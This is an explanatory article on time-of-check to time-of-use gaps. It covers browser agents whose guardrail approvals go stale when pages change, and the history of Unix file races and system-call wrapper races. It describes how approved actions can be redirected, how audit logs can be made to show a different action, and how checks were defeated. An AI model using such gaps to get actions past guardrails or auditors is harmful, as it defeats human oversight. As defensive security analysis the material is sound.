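# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in browser agents

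## How a browser agent acts and where its check can go stale

A browser agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to finish a task for someone, such as buying a ticket, filling in a form or summarising a news story. The agent takes a snapshot of the page, spends some seconds working out what to do, and then acts on the live page, whose scripts have kept running. If the part of the page that the action depended on has changed, the click can land on something the agent didn't choose.

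Security engineers have long called this kind of fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it were unchanged. In browser agents the fault also undermines oversight, because many agents have a guardrail, which is a rule, a second model or a person that approves or blocks an action before the program carries it out. An approval offers little protection if the action does something different by the time it reaches the page. The gap is the interval between a check and the moment the action takes effect.

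### One step of the loop

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design as a cycle of perception, reasoning, action and feedback. In the version described in Google's *Computer use* guide for developers, the developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click, and the same response may include a separate safety system's verdict that the action is allowed, needs the user's confirmation, or is blocked. If the verdict permits the action, the application carries it out in the browser. The application takes a new screenshot and requests the next action only after that.

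*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts browser agents into those that read structured text, those that look at screenshots, and those that do both. The structured text comes from the DOM, the browser's live tree of a page's elements, which scripts can change at any time, or from the accessibility tree, a simpler description of the page that gives each control's role, label and state. Either way, the model gets a copy that does not update when the page changes.

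Planning takes up much of the time between observing a page and acting on it. Jiang and colleagues report that a single reasoning step takes 5 to 15 seconds. Some designs also take several actions from one observation. In the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the application runs every action in a returned list, in order, before it captures the screen again. The third click in such a list relies on a screenshot taken before the first two clicks, either of which may have changed the page.

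After the agent plans an action and any required approval is given, the application sends the action to the live page. Developers can put a wrapper around that last call, which is code that enforces the guardrail's verdict at the point of execution. The page keeps running during all of these steps. Jiang and colleagues note that the browser treats the agent as one more source of input events, and that the web offers no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the program decides what to do.

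### How an action names its target

A click has to say where it goes, and the choice of method matters a good deal for what follows.

Agents that work from screenshots most commonly use screen coordinates to act. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes a model that receives a screenshot and returns click coordinates. Google's version uses a 1000-by-1000 grid that the application scales to the real window. The click goes to whatever is on top at that point on the screen.

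An element reference instead identifies a particular control by a selector, a path through the DOM or an accessibility identifier. OpenAI's guide, as it stood in November 2026, shows both methods. In one sample, the model clicks a point on a picture of a parcel-pickup page. In the other, it reads a visitor-badge form as a list of labelled controls and selects the one with the reference "save". If a layout shift moves the button down the page, the reference still leads to it.

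A navigation action contains a web address. The page can't change that address, but the response depends on the server, which may redirect the browser to another address. The guardrail may not have approved this second address, even if it approved the first.

### Two checks, and how old each one is

The agent's observation of the page and the guardrail's verdict are both checks, and either can go stale. The agent relies on its observation to judge whether an action is a sensible next move. For example, the model chooses to click a button because it saw the button there. The guardrail's verdict supports the separate judgement that the action is acceptable.

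A safety verdict also rests on a snapshot of the interface. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for guardrails, gives the guardrail the user's original instruction, the candidate action and the state of the interface just before the action (a screenshot plus an accessibility tree). The guardrail then labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, a guardrail for agents that operate computers, which judges much the same things along with a summary of earlier steps. Neither guardrail has access to the page as it will be when the action executes. If a guardrail reads the same screenshot as the agent, its verdict applies to the page as it was when the screenshot was taken. In the loop in Google's guide, for example, the safety verdict comes back with the proposed action, and the next screenshot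 follows execution. A user who takes a minute to press "confirm" is therefore confirming a click on a page last captured more than a minute ago.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for treating the verdict as a check in its own right, using an example from business software. A hypothetical insurance agent can settle claims on its own if the payout is under $5,000. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money is sent, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which only a senior reviewer may approve. The agent's approval was correct when given but is no longer valid for this payment. Checking permissions alone would miss the problem, because the agent is still allowed to use the payment system. The same problem could also arise outside insurance.

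How long is the gap? The main published measurements start the clock at the observation. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed a desktop agent from the capture of the screenshot to the dispatch of the input and found a mean of 6.51 seconds over ten tasks, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23. A guardrail that runs a model adds its own time to this:

- In Ning and colleagues' live tests, DeAction accounted for 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step. When its quick first check was enough to approve the action, the delay was 3.2 seconds.
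- *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step for its guard model, against 3.75 seconds for the agent alone. Another guard model, which returned only a bare safe-or-unsafe label, needed 0.15 seconds. These agents called software tools and did not drive a browser, so the figures carry over only roughly.

There is less evidence on how long human approvers take. In one experiment in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants spent an average of 13.8 to 23.9 seconds per task intervening to help a web agent, depending on the kind of task. These participants were intervening rather than approving actions, and they were already at the screen, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale. Someone away from the screen will take longer. Careful review, by a model or a person, gives the page more time to change before the agent acts.

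Total delay does not show at which stage an action failed, however. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separate four events: the page changes, the agent receives an observation, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives it. They describe two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both took 400 milliseconds from observation to receipt, and both failed. In the first, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click. Chen and Wang call an action invalidated if it was right at commitment but wrong by the time the application received it. In the second, the notification had disappeared before commitment, but the agent's latest observation still showed it. Faster delivery would help in the first case, and fresher observation in the second. They call an action stale only when it rests on an old observation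 although a newer one was available.

Jones and colleagues found in 2025 that agents generally acted after a single planning stage, without re-checking. That has begun to change. OpenAI's sample code now checks a click a second time just before sending it, with the comment that "the page may have changed after approval".

### What counts as a fault

Pages change all the time, mostly without consequence, so a useful definition has to pick out the changes that matter. Jiang and colleagues do it as follows. Let *t<sub>c</sub>* be the time at which the agent captures its observation and *t<sub>u</sub>* the time at which the action reaches the page. Write *s<sub>c</sub>* and *s<sub>u</sub>* for the state of the page at those two times. For an action *a* and a state *s*, let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the target binding: the concrete element or value that *a* refers to in *s*. There is a TOCTOU vulnerability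 when

*s<sub>c</sub>* ≠ *s<sub>u</sub>* and Bind(*a*, *s<sub>c</sub>*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s<sub>u</sub>*).

In words: the page differs between check and use, and the same action now refers to something else.

The first condition, that the state has changed, is not enough for a fault. Suppose the agent is about to click "Continue" and, while it plans, a clock on the page ticks over and a comment counter goes from 41 to 42. The state has changed, but the click still refers to the same button, so there is no fault. The second condition, that the binding differs, is sufficient because it implies the first. Bind depends only on the action and the state, so if the action is the same and the binding differs, the state must differ too.

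*Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes an assumption called "visual atomicity" to agents on Android phones, which is that the screen at the moment of action is identical to the screen at the moment of observation. Agents do behave as though this were true, but safety requires much less. A guardrail that enforced visual atomicity would block a click on "Continue" just because the clock on the screen had changed.

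The definition is clearest for clicks that hit the wrong element, but the word "value" makes other cases harder to classify. In one case from Jiang and colleagues' test set, the user wants a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price refreshes to $700 before the click arrives. The "buy" button hasn't changed, so this counts as a fault only if Bind covers the price behind the decision as well as the element, and inspecting the button won't reveal the new price. A one-time login code that expires before the agent submits it is even harder to fit in, because the field and the digits stay the same and only the server's acceptance of them has changed. Jiang and colleagues count this as a vulnerability too, which seems right in spirit but stretches the definition.

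The same formula also applies to the guardrail. If *t<sub>c</sub>* is the time of the page state that the guardrail judged, the formula describes an approval that no longer fits the action.

### The Forbes homepage, twice

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the fault with the *Forbes* homepage. At *t*<sub>1</sub>, the page finishes its first render and shows an ordinary reading view, and the agent picks where to click to continue reading. At *t*<sub>2</sub>, a late-loading advertisement appears as an overlay and covers part of the area the agent meant to click, before the click arrives at *t*<sub>3</sub>.

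Suppose first that the action is "click at this point". At *t*<sub>1</sub>, the point belongs to the reading view. At *t*<sub>3</sub>, it belongs to the advertisement if the overlay covers it. The click then opens the advertiser's page, and the agent's next screenshot shows a site it did not intend to visit. A guardrail that checked the page at *t*<sub>1</sub> approved a click to continue reading, but the agent clicked on an ad.

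Now suppose the action is "click this element", with a reference to the control in the DOM. The reference points to the control at *t*<sub>1</sub> and still does at *t*<sub>3</sub>, when the control is in the tree underneath the advertisement. The page has changed as much as before, but the binding is the same, so there is no fault under the definition. If the advertisement's script had removed the control, the action would most likely have failed with an error, which is far better than clicking the wrong thing.

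Jiang and colleagues did not test the *Forbes* page, which is only an illustration, but they found a similar pattern on other pages. Agents that clicked by coordinates misclicked when the layout changed, while agents that used element references often did not. References can still fail if a page changes an element's identifier or visibility, or changes which element receives a click at a given place. They also don't protect against the $700 ticket. All ten agents in the study failed on at least one kind of change.

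### How this differs from prompt injection

A TOCTOU fault can make an agent do the wrong thing even when the model's reasoning is correct. Xu describes trials in which a desktop agent read a checkout form properly and returned the right position for the order button, but the click went elsewhere. Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection, which causes harm through the model's reasoning. Someone plants text in a web page or a file, and the model treats it as an instruction. Jiang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study and consider an adversary who controls a website but doesn't tamper with the agent, the model or the prompt.

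Defences against prompt injection do not automatically help with time-of-check to time-of-use gaps. Google's guide, for example, offers an optional scan of screenshots for hidden hostile instructions. On the *Forbes* page, this scan would find nothing at *t*<sub>1</sub> because the advertisement has not loaded yet, and the advertisement contains no hostile instructions when it does load.

A check can also go stale without an attacker. Xu's formal definition requires one, since it counts a click as a violation only when an element under the attacker's control receives it. Jiang and colleagues' definition does not, and it fits the web better, because cookie banners, rotating carousels, late-loading advertisements and refreshing prices can all change what an action refers to on pages whose owners mean no harm. Chen and Wang's experiments involve no attacker. In one, an agent has to click a moving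 balloon. It picks the right position for the image it has, but in the example they show, the click misses by 84 pixels.

It is harder to say how often this happens in everyday use. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, a 2026 study of software that lets agents operate graphical interfaces. It attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to evidence about the interface that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. That category includes controls that were never on the screen, so the share due to staleness alone must be smaller, but how much smaller is unclear from this figure.

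## Unix file races and their repairs, 1970s to 2009

Unix programmers faced this fault in file handling long before browser agents existed. A program checks a file by name, the name comes to refer to a different file, and the program then uses the name as if it still referred to the first. Some repairs work well, but repeating the check many times failed despite a convincing argument for it.

### The race between access() and open()

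Most Unix programs run with the permissions of whoever starts them. For programs that need more, an administrator can set them as "setuid", which makes them run with their owner's permissions instead. If the owner is root, the administrator account, the program can open any file on the machine. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, give the example of a printing program that runs as root because ordinary users can't write to the print queue. It should print only files that the user could read anyway, but being able to open a file as root doesn't show that the user has permission to read it.

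In 1979 Unix gained a system call to deal with this. (A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.) The new call, access(), reports whether the person running the program could use a given file. The intended pattern was to call access() first and then, if the answer was yes, open(). Bishop and Dilger describe how this goes wrong in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996):

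1. A user asks a privileged program to write to a file named /tmp/X. The program calls access(), and the answer is that the user may write to it.
2. Before the program's next call, the user deletes the file and makes /tmp/X a second name for the system's password file.
3. The program calls open() on /tmp/X. It is running as root, so the kernel opens the password file, and the program writes to it.

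Both calls worked correctly, but on different files. Dean and Hu (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, point out that each Unix system call is atomic, meaning that nothing else can intervene while it happens, but a sequence of calls has no such guarantee. In the notation used above for browser agents, the action *a* is "open /tmp/X", Bind(*a*, *s<sub>c</sub>*) is the user's own file, and Bind(*a*, *s<sub>u</sub>*) is the password file.

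### From 1974 to a working definition

The general fault is older than access(). W. S. McPhee defined it in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1974, in a passage that Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues quote in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (2008). According to Bishop and Dilger, two American studies of operating-system security later classed it among errors of timing or synchronisation. These were the RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, whose final report is *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), and the Protection Analysis project, which reported in 1978.

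It is less clear who first noticed the access() race. Dean and Hu looked for a description published between 1979 and 1992 and found none, although Dean remembered the race as folklore from the late 1980s. A 1993 public security advisory documented it in the terminal program xterm.

Bishop and Dilger then defined the file version, which they call a binding flaw, in terms a programmer could apply. An attacker can exploit a binding flaw only if two conditions hold. The programming condition is that a program makes two calls in sequence, the second relying on the first, and the kernel must look up a name in between. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. The same code can therefore be dangerous in a shared directory such as /tmp but harmless in one that only trusted users can alter.

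They also built a simple scanner for the programming condition and ran it on sendmail, a mail program with a long record of break-ins. It flagged 24 pairs of calls, and inspection showed that five were real flaws. One of the five let a user loosen the permissions on somebody else's file. They also used Rice's theorem, a standard result in computability theory, to show that a perfect scanner is impossible, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind.

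The flaw remained common after its definition was published. Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007 for "symlink attacks" alone. These attacks use a symbolic link, a small file that redirects the kernel to another path.

### Names and objects

The kernel looks up a path name such as /home/ann/notes one component at a time, and it starts again at every call that uses the name. Bishop (1995), in *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws*, describes this kind of binding as "late and transient". A program can instead use a file descriptor, a number that the kernel gives it when it opens a file. That binding is "early and permanent" because the descriptor refers to the same file until the program closes it, even if someone deletes the file and gives its name to another.

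Bishop and Dilger express the weakness of names as a formula. Let *w*(*I*, *o*) be true if an untrusted user can change what *o* refers to during the interval *I*. Then for a path through directories *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>n</sub>* to a file *f*,

*w*(*I*, *d*<sub>1</sub>/…/*d<sub>n</sub>*/*f*) = *w*(*I*, *d*<sub>1</sub>) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*I*, *d<sub>n</sub>*) ∨ *w*(*I*, *f*),

where ∨ means "or". A path is only as stable as its least stable component, so locking down the last directory achieves little if someone can swap one higher up.

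In a browser agent, screen coordinates behave like path names, and so does a selector that the agent looks up again when it clicks. A reference to a particular element is closer to a file descriptor.

### The repairs and what each removes

A program that holds a file descriptor doesn't need to look up the file's name a second time. Sendmail had a flaw because it read a file's permissions by name and later set permissions by name. Its author fixed this with fchmod(), a call that changes permissions through a descriptor. Bishop shows that opening the file first and then calling access() on its name also fails, because the attacker can have the protected file in place for the open and a harmless one for the check. Every step after the open, including the check, has to go through the descriptor. He therefore proposed a new call, faccess(), that would test the user's rights on an open descriptor.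 Tsafrir and colleagues think that this can't work, because Unix permissions depend on the directories along the path as well as on the file, and one file can have several paths, only some of which the user can access.

Another approach is to combine the check and the use. Dean and Hu suggest an option for open(), O_RUID, that would make the kernel apply the real user's permissions while it opens the file, leaving no separate check to go stale. A program can get much the same effect on an unmodified kernel by starting a child process that permanently gives up root's permissions, opens the file as the user and passes the descriptor back. Bishop says of this kind of arrangement that names can still change, but harmlessly, because the child can't open anything the user couldn't. The method is slow, taking 135 microseconds on Linux in tests by Borisov and colleagues, against 3 for the unsafe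 pair of calls. It is also hard to port, because the calls for dropping permissions behave differently across versions of Unix and sometimes fail silently.

Races also occur when programs create files. If a program checks that a temporary name is free and then creates the file, an attacker can plant a link under that name in between, and the program overwrites whatever the link points to. A program can avoid this by asking open() to create the file only if nothing has that name. To protect programs that don't do this, Cowan, Beattie and colleagues modified the kernel in *RaceGuard* (2001) to record names a program has found free and refuse the open if a file has since appeared under that name.

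Restricting how the kernel resolves names leaves the gap in place but prevents some ways of exploiting it. The O_NOFOLLOW option makes open() fail if the name is a symbolic link, but it checks only the last component of the path, so a link earlier in the path can still redirect a program. Tsafrir and colleagues describe a script that deletes old files under /tmp after checking that a directory there is not a link. If the directory becomes a link to the system's configuration directory before the deletion, the script removes the real password file. Directory permissions can also help. Bishop reports a fix for a mail program in which administrators set the mail directory's permissions so that users couldn't replace one another's mailboxes, and made sure that every user always had one. This removes the environmental condition an attack needs but doesn't correct the faulty code, so the vulnerability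 returns if a mailbox ever disappears.

Programs can also replace a file atomically by writing the new version under a temporary name and then using rename() to put it in place of the old one. Other programs then find either the complete old version or the complete new one. This protects the contents from interruption, but it doesn't guarantee that the file ends up in the intended directory. The SunOS passwd program replaced files this way, and Bishop describes an attack on it. Users could tell passwd which password file to update, and it looked up the path again at each stage. An attacker could change where the directory part of the path led between stages, so that the finished file landed in another user's home directory and granted access to that user's account.

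### Checking many times

Kernel changes take years to spread, and dropping permissions is messy. Dean and Hu asked whether an ordinary program could make access() safe with the calls it already had. They first proved that no method can do so with certainty, given three assumptions:

- The program can check the user's rights only through the file's name.
- No call that checks those rights also returns a descriptor, or any other fixed reference to the file, in the same step.
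- The attacker can win every race, that is, can always make a change between two of the program's calls.

The proof treats the program as a sequence of calls, some of which check access. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and puts the protected file back just after it. Every check is made on the permitted file, while all other calls act on the protected one. The program therefore never gets inconsistent results that would reveal the swaps, and adding checks only means the attacker has to make more of them.

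Their way out was to drop the third assumption. Suppose the attacker wins any single race only with probability *p*. The program calls access() and open() as usual, then repeats the pair *k* times, and each time it confirms that it has opened the same file as before. That makes 2*k* + 2 calls in alternation. Each access() needs the permitted file and each open() needs the protected one, so the attacker has to swap files in every space between calls, and there are 2*k* + 1 of those. If the races are independent, the attack succeeds with probability of about

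*p*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>.

The program's work grows linearly with *k*, while the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially. With *p* = 0.1 and Dean and Hu's recommended *k* = 7, that chance is 10<sup>−15</sup>.

Their measurements seemed to show a comfortable safety margin. Against the unrepeated pair, their attack succeeded 14 times in a million on one single-processor machine and 117,573 times in a million on a two-processor machine. They then added pauses to the program to make the races easy to win. With the pauses, the attack succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, 43,479 times with one and 550 times with five, roughly as the formula predicts. They also recognized that an attacker who could keep perfectly in step with the program would have *p* close to 1, so they added random delays to prevent that.

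A year later Borisov and colleagues beat the defence at *k* = 7 in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. If the fifteen races are independent, even a 92% success rate means winning each race more than 99% of the time. With *k* raised to 100, the attack still succeeded in 22 to 100 of 100 trials, depending on the system. Randomizing the order of the calls didn't stop the attack either.

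The multiplication was correct, but *p* was not small. Dean and Hu had measured how often an attacker won when the program ran at its normal speed, but an attacker could slow each call by supplying a name that took a long time to look up. The attacker could also tell when each call had begun, which defeated the random delays. Hu conceded on his own website that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished".

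Tsafrir and colleagues tried to rescue the idea in 2008 by preventing the attacker from controlling how long the lookup took. Their program follows the path itself, one component at a time, and repeats the check on each component before moving to the next. In their tests, the program gave attackers unusually good information by announcing each step before taking it. The attackers still won at most about 6% of rounds. With files on a local disk, the expected wait on the most vulnerable machine was a little over a month for seven wins in a row and 53 years for nine. With files on a network server, the shortest expected wait for nine wins was 0.8 years. They said that the experiment was not a proof and that the method relied on attackers being unable to slow the program down consistently.

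That assumption also failed. In *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009), Cai, Gui and Johnson defeated the revised defence by slowing the program in a different way, which works even when the program looks up only a single path component. They advised programmers to use methods with a proof of safety.

### Binding early, or making one step of two

Dean and Hu's theorem makes two assumptions besides the one about the attacker's speed, and a repair that breaks either of the two doesn't depend on luck.

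The first assumption fails if the program opens the object first and then checks the object it has opened. Tsafrir and colleagues outlined a version of this alongside their probabilistic defence and developed it in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*. The program opens the path one component at a time and uses the permissions attached to each open descriptor to decide whether the user may go further. It needs no repeated checks. It also avoids the problem they raised with faccess(), because the program follows the path itself and can take into account the directories it passed through.

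Early binding keeps the program on the same file, but the file's contents can still change. Bishop and Dilger note that when a program reads a file, an attacker can exploit the race just by changing the contents. The plane ticket whose price rose before the click is a similar case.

The second assumption fails if one call both checks and opens the file, as with O_RUID. A combined step can cover contents as well as identity, but the kernel has to provide it for a file's permissions, and the seller's server has to provide it for a ticket's price.

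## System-call wrappers and why they could be raced, 1996 to today

In the Unix file races, the privileged programs did their own checks. In the 1990s researchers also began to put the check outside the program, so that it would hold even for an untrusted program. They used system-call interposition, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and allows, denies or alters them. This resembles a browser agent with a guardrail, and it had a similar weakness. In several of these systems, a hostile program could get approval for one action and have the kernel perform another.

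### One request under Janus

The usual early example of a system-call wrapper is Janus, which Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and colleagues first described in 1996. According to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), notes for an operating systems course, the problem behind it came from the web. The Netscape browser passed PostScript documents to a viewer called Ghostscript, and a PostScript document could contain commands to read and write other files or to start programs. Anyone who got a user to open a document could damage that user's files. Rewriting every viewer to be secure would have been hard. But a viewer can reach files, the network and other programs only through system calls, so restricting those calls limits the damage without any change to the viewer.

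Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, a 2003 paper about building a later version of Janus, follows one request through the system:

1. The program calls open() on a file named "foo", and control passes to the kernel.
2. A small Janus module in the kernel intercepts the call, puts the program to sleep and notifies a separate Janus process.
3. That process fetches the details of the call, compares them with a policy the user has supplied, and returns a verdict.
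4. If the verdict is "allow", the kernel goes on with the call as normal. If it is "deny", the program gets an error.

The part of the program that made the call is paused during step 3. Other programs keep running, and so do the program's other threads, which are parts of it that run at the same time and share its memory. Anything they can change may be different by step 4.

### What a reference monitor has to do

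The standard for this kind of checker is the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the resources they request. It comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. According to Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test.

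Wrappers appear to meet all three requirements for a reference monitor. They can run inside the kernel's protection, they sit on the path that system calls take, and they can be short (the kernel part of Janus had under 2,000 lines of code). In *Concurrency and security*, a 2014 Cambridge lecture, Watson summarizes the problem as "No time axis in neat picture". The usual diagram shows a request passing through the monitor to the resource, but doesn't show that the request can change along the way.

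The monitor must check the same thing the kernel then uses, so calling it every time isn't enough. This could be a fourth requirement on Anderson's list, or "always invoked" may already cover it, because if a program gets approval for one file and receives another, the monitor never checked its access to the second file.

### Garfinkel's five pitfalls

The Janus team rewrote their system several times, and Garfinkel sorted the mistakes they found into five kinds. Each has a counterpart in a wrapper around browser actions. The browser examples below are hypothetical but follow from how browsers work.

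The first pitfall is copying the operating system's state or logic. Suppose a web server is allowed to accept connections on port 80 over TCP but not UDP. Janus kept its own record of which protocol each of the program's numbered sockets used (a socket is one end of a network connection). It did not update this record when a system call made an existing number refer to a different socket, so the record could show TCP where the kernel had UDP, and Janus would then approve a forbidden action. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the mistake for years. The fix was to look up the protocol in the kernel each time. Janus also had its own code for working out which file a path leads to, which handled some unusual cases incorrectly. Calling the kernel's code instead made the policy process several hundred lines shorter. A browser wrapper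 would have the same problem if it kept its own list of which site was open in which tab, because a page can navigate by itself and leave the list out of date.

Janus could also miss indirect paths to a resource. A program forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, because the kernel may write a copy of its memory to disk. Programs can also pass open file descriptors to one another. If one confined program can read private data and another can use the network, the pair can leak the data even though neither breaks its own policy. In a browser, a wrapper might check every address the agent proposes to visit but miss addresses that a page's script loads after an ordinary click.

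Races are the pitfall most relevant here. In Garfinkel's words, "access is granted, but not the access that Janus approved". In one example, a thread asks to open a file called "shadow" while the program's working directory is /tmp, and Janus approves. A second thread asks to change the working directory to /etc, and Janus approves that too. If the directory changes first, the open call reaches the system's protected password file, even though neither approval was wrong by itself. A browser agent that runs actions in parallel could have the same problem if a guardrail approves "delete the selected message" while a draft is selected, and separately approves selecting a different message. Garfinkel had no full solution for threads, and Janus didn't support programs that used them.

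It is also easy to cut a complex interface in the wrong place. The Janus team tried to stop races on symbolic links by forbidding parts of the file interface. They considered three rules, and each left a hole:

- Forbidding links to files outside the policy did nothing about links that already existed or that other programs had made.
- Forbidding a program to create or rename links left it free to rename a whole directory with a link inside.
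- Refusing to open links, with the O_NOFOLLOW option, did nothing about links earlier in the path.

Garfinkel concluded that forbidding operations could not solve the problem in general. Linux has since added an option to refuse symbolic links anywhere in a path, which the MIT notes list as a recent addition. There are many ways to make similar mistakes in a browser wrapper. For example, it might block clicks on "Place order" but allow typing, even though pressing Enter in a text field can submit the same form.

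Finally, denying a call has side effects. Many programs start with root permissions and drop them by calling setuid(). If a wrapper blocks that call and the program doesn't check whether it succeeded, the program continues as root, so the wrapper has made the machine less safe. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common FreeBSD programs and advised either allowing such calls or stopping the program. On Solaris, some programs hung because they kept retrying a call that the wrapper had aborted. Similarly, if a guardrail blocks a browser agent from clicking "Log out" on a shared computer, the agent might carry on as though it had logged out.

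### Two readings of the same argument

The most damaging races against wrappers came from the way Unix programs pass a system call's arguments, the details of the request, to the kernel. A program passes short arguments, such as numbers, directly, and the kernel copies them at once. The program leaves longer ones, such as file names or network addresses, in its own memory and passes only their location. To check a file name, a wrapper has to read it from that memory, and the kernel reads it again when it performs the call. If another thread changes the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a different file from the one the wrapper approved.

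In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003), Provos described this gap and said he had closed it. His system, Systrace, shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD. Like Janus, it consulted a separate process about calls that needed a closer look. If no rule covered a call, it could open a window and wait for the user to decide. To prevent races, Systrace replaced the program's arguments with the copies it had checked. Provos wrote that these copies were in the kernel, where the program could read but not change them, and concluded that the kernel executed only calls that had passed the check.

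Four years later, Watson tested Systrace and two other wrapper systems, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) and CerbNG, and defeated policies running on all three. The Systrace versions he examined kept the protected copies in a reserved part of the program's own memory, where the program's other threads could change them. On OpenBSD, other processes could get access to the area too. The principle in Provos's paper was sound, since a value that nobody else can change can't be raced, but the shipped code didn't follow it.

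GSWTK came with 23 wrappers for Unix. Watson confirmed the attack on some of them by experiment and inspected the rest, and found that 16 had at least one vulnerability. Those with none included a wrapper that counted system calls, another that looked for suspicious sequences of calls, and a third that denied all privileged operations. The first two needed only the system-call number, and the third used the kernel's own record of the program's privileges, so none of them read anything that the program could change after the check.

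The gap between check and use was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in GSWTK, which ran entirely in the kernel. In Systrace, which handed each decision to another process, it was over 100,000 cycles, and for one policy over 430,000. On Watson's 3.2-gigahertz machine, these gaps ranged from about 1.6 microseconds to more than 134. Their length had no measurable effect on the effort an attack required, and Watson reports a 100% success rate across the packages. Single-processor computers were also vulnerable, because the kernel sometimes pauses in the middle of a call to wait for the disk, and other threads run in the meantime.

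Xu measured a mean gap of 6.51 seconds in a desktop agent, about four million times as long as 5,000 of those cycles. Watson's finding that a shorter gap gave no protection against an attacker who could time the change applies to web pages too, but his success rate doesn't, because his attacking code ran on the same machine as the wrapper and shared memory with the program making the call. Dean and Hu's repeated file checks had failed for a related reason two years earlier. In a 2014 lecture, Watson stated the general principle that someone can widen any narrow gap in a way the designer doesn't expect.

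### Checks, logs and replaced values

Watson sorted the attacks by what the wrapper was doing with the argument.

A program that wins a race against a policy check can perform an action the policy forbids. Sysjail, a set of Systrace rules, confined programs to particular network addresses. Watson got a program out of this confinement by changing an address after Sysjail had accepted it.

Winning a race against an audit system makes its log wrong. A prerelease version of Sudo, a tool that lets users run approved commands with someone else's permissions, had a monitor mode that used Systrace to record those commands. Watson made it record command lines different from the ones that ran, and could then hide all further activity from the log. Such an attack matters even if it bypasses no policy, because investigators rely on the log. For a browser agent, the equivalent record is a screenshot taken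 before each click. If the page changes before the click arrives, the log shows the action the agent intended, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong.

Some wrappers replace an unsafe value with a safe one instead of refusing it, and a replacement race undoes that correction. One GSWTK wrapper, for example, redirected programs to substitute files, but an attacker could change the path again after the wrapper had replaced it. Watson knew of no earlier research on the audit and replacement races, and a browser wrapper could be vulnerable to both. If it corrected the amount in a payment form, for instance, the page's script could change the amount again before the form was sent.

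In all these cases, the literal value changes. Watson calls them syntactic races, and distinguishes them from semantic races, in which the value stays the same but its meaning changes. A semantic race occurs when the file name /tmp/X comes to refer to the password file, or when the layout moves before a click at fixed coordinates. A repair that freezes the argument stops only syntactic races.

### Repairs that keep the wrapper

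Lee Badger suggested a second check after the call, with remedial action if something had gone wrong. Watson thought this would be difficult, because some calls have complicated effects, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection, and because the second check would have its own atomicity problem. Similarly, an agent that checks the receipt after buying a ticket may discover the wrong price only after it has paid.

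CerbNG tried to lock the memory holding a call's arguments until the call finished. Done properly, this prevents the arguments from changing. But memory protection applies to whole pages, which are fixed-size blocks, and a page may also hold unrelated data that another thread may legitimately need to change. A well-behaved program can then fail for no visible reason. The wrapper must also cover every way a program could write to the same memory, and Watson found several that CerbNG had missed or protected incorrectly.

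Janus used a more reliable method, copying each long argument into the kernel once, checking the copy, and making the kernel use that copy for the call. About a quarter of the Janus kernel module served this purpose. SLIC, an earlier interposition system, did something similar for all such arguments, and Watson notes that the extra copying added substantial overhead. Neither approach stops semantic races, because what a copied name refers to can still change after the check.

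A proxy deals with both problems. In Ostia, a later system that Garfinkel and others built, and in Mark Seaborn's Plash, the confined program can't open files directly. It sends a message to a monitor process, which opens the file and passes back a descriptor. The monitor checks and uses its own copy of the name, and the descriptor stays bound to the file that the monitor opened. The monitor still has to avoid file races while looking up the name, but it can do so with careful code that doesn't involve the untrusted program. In general, a proxy performs the action it has checked, whereas Janus and Systrace only gave permission for it.

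### Checking where the kernel uses the object

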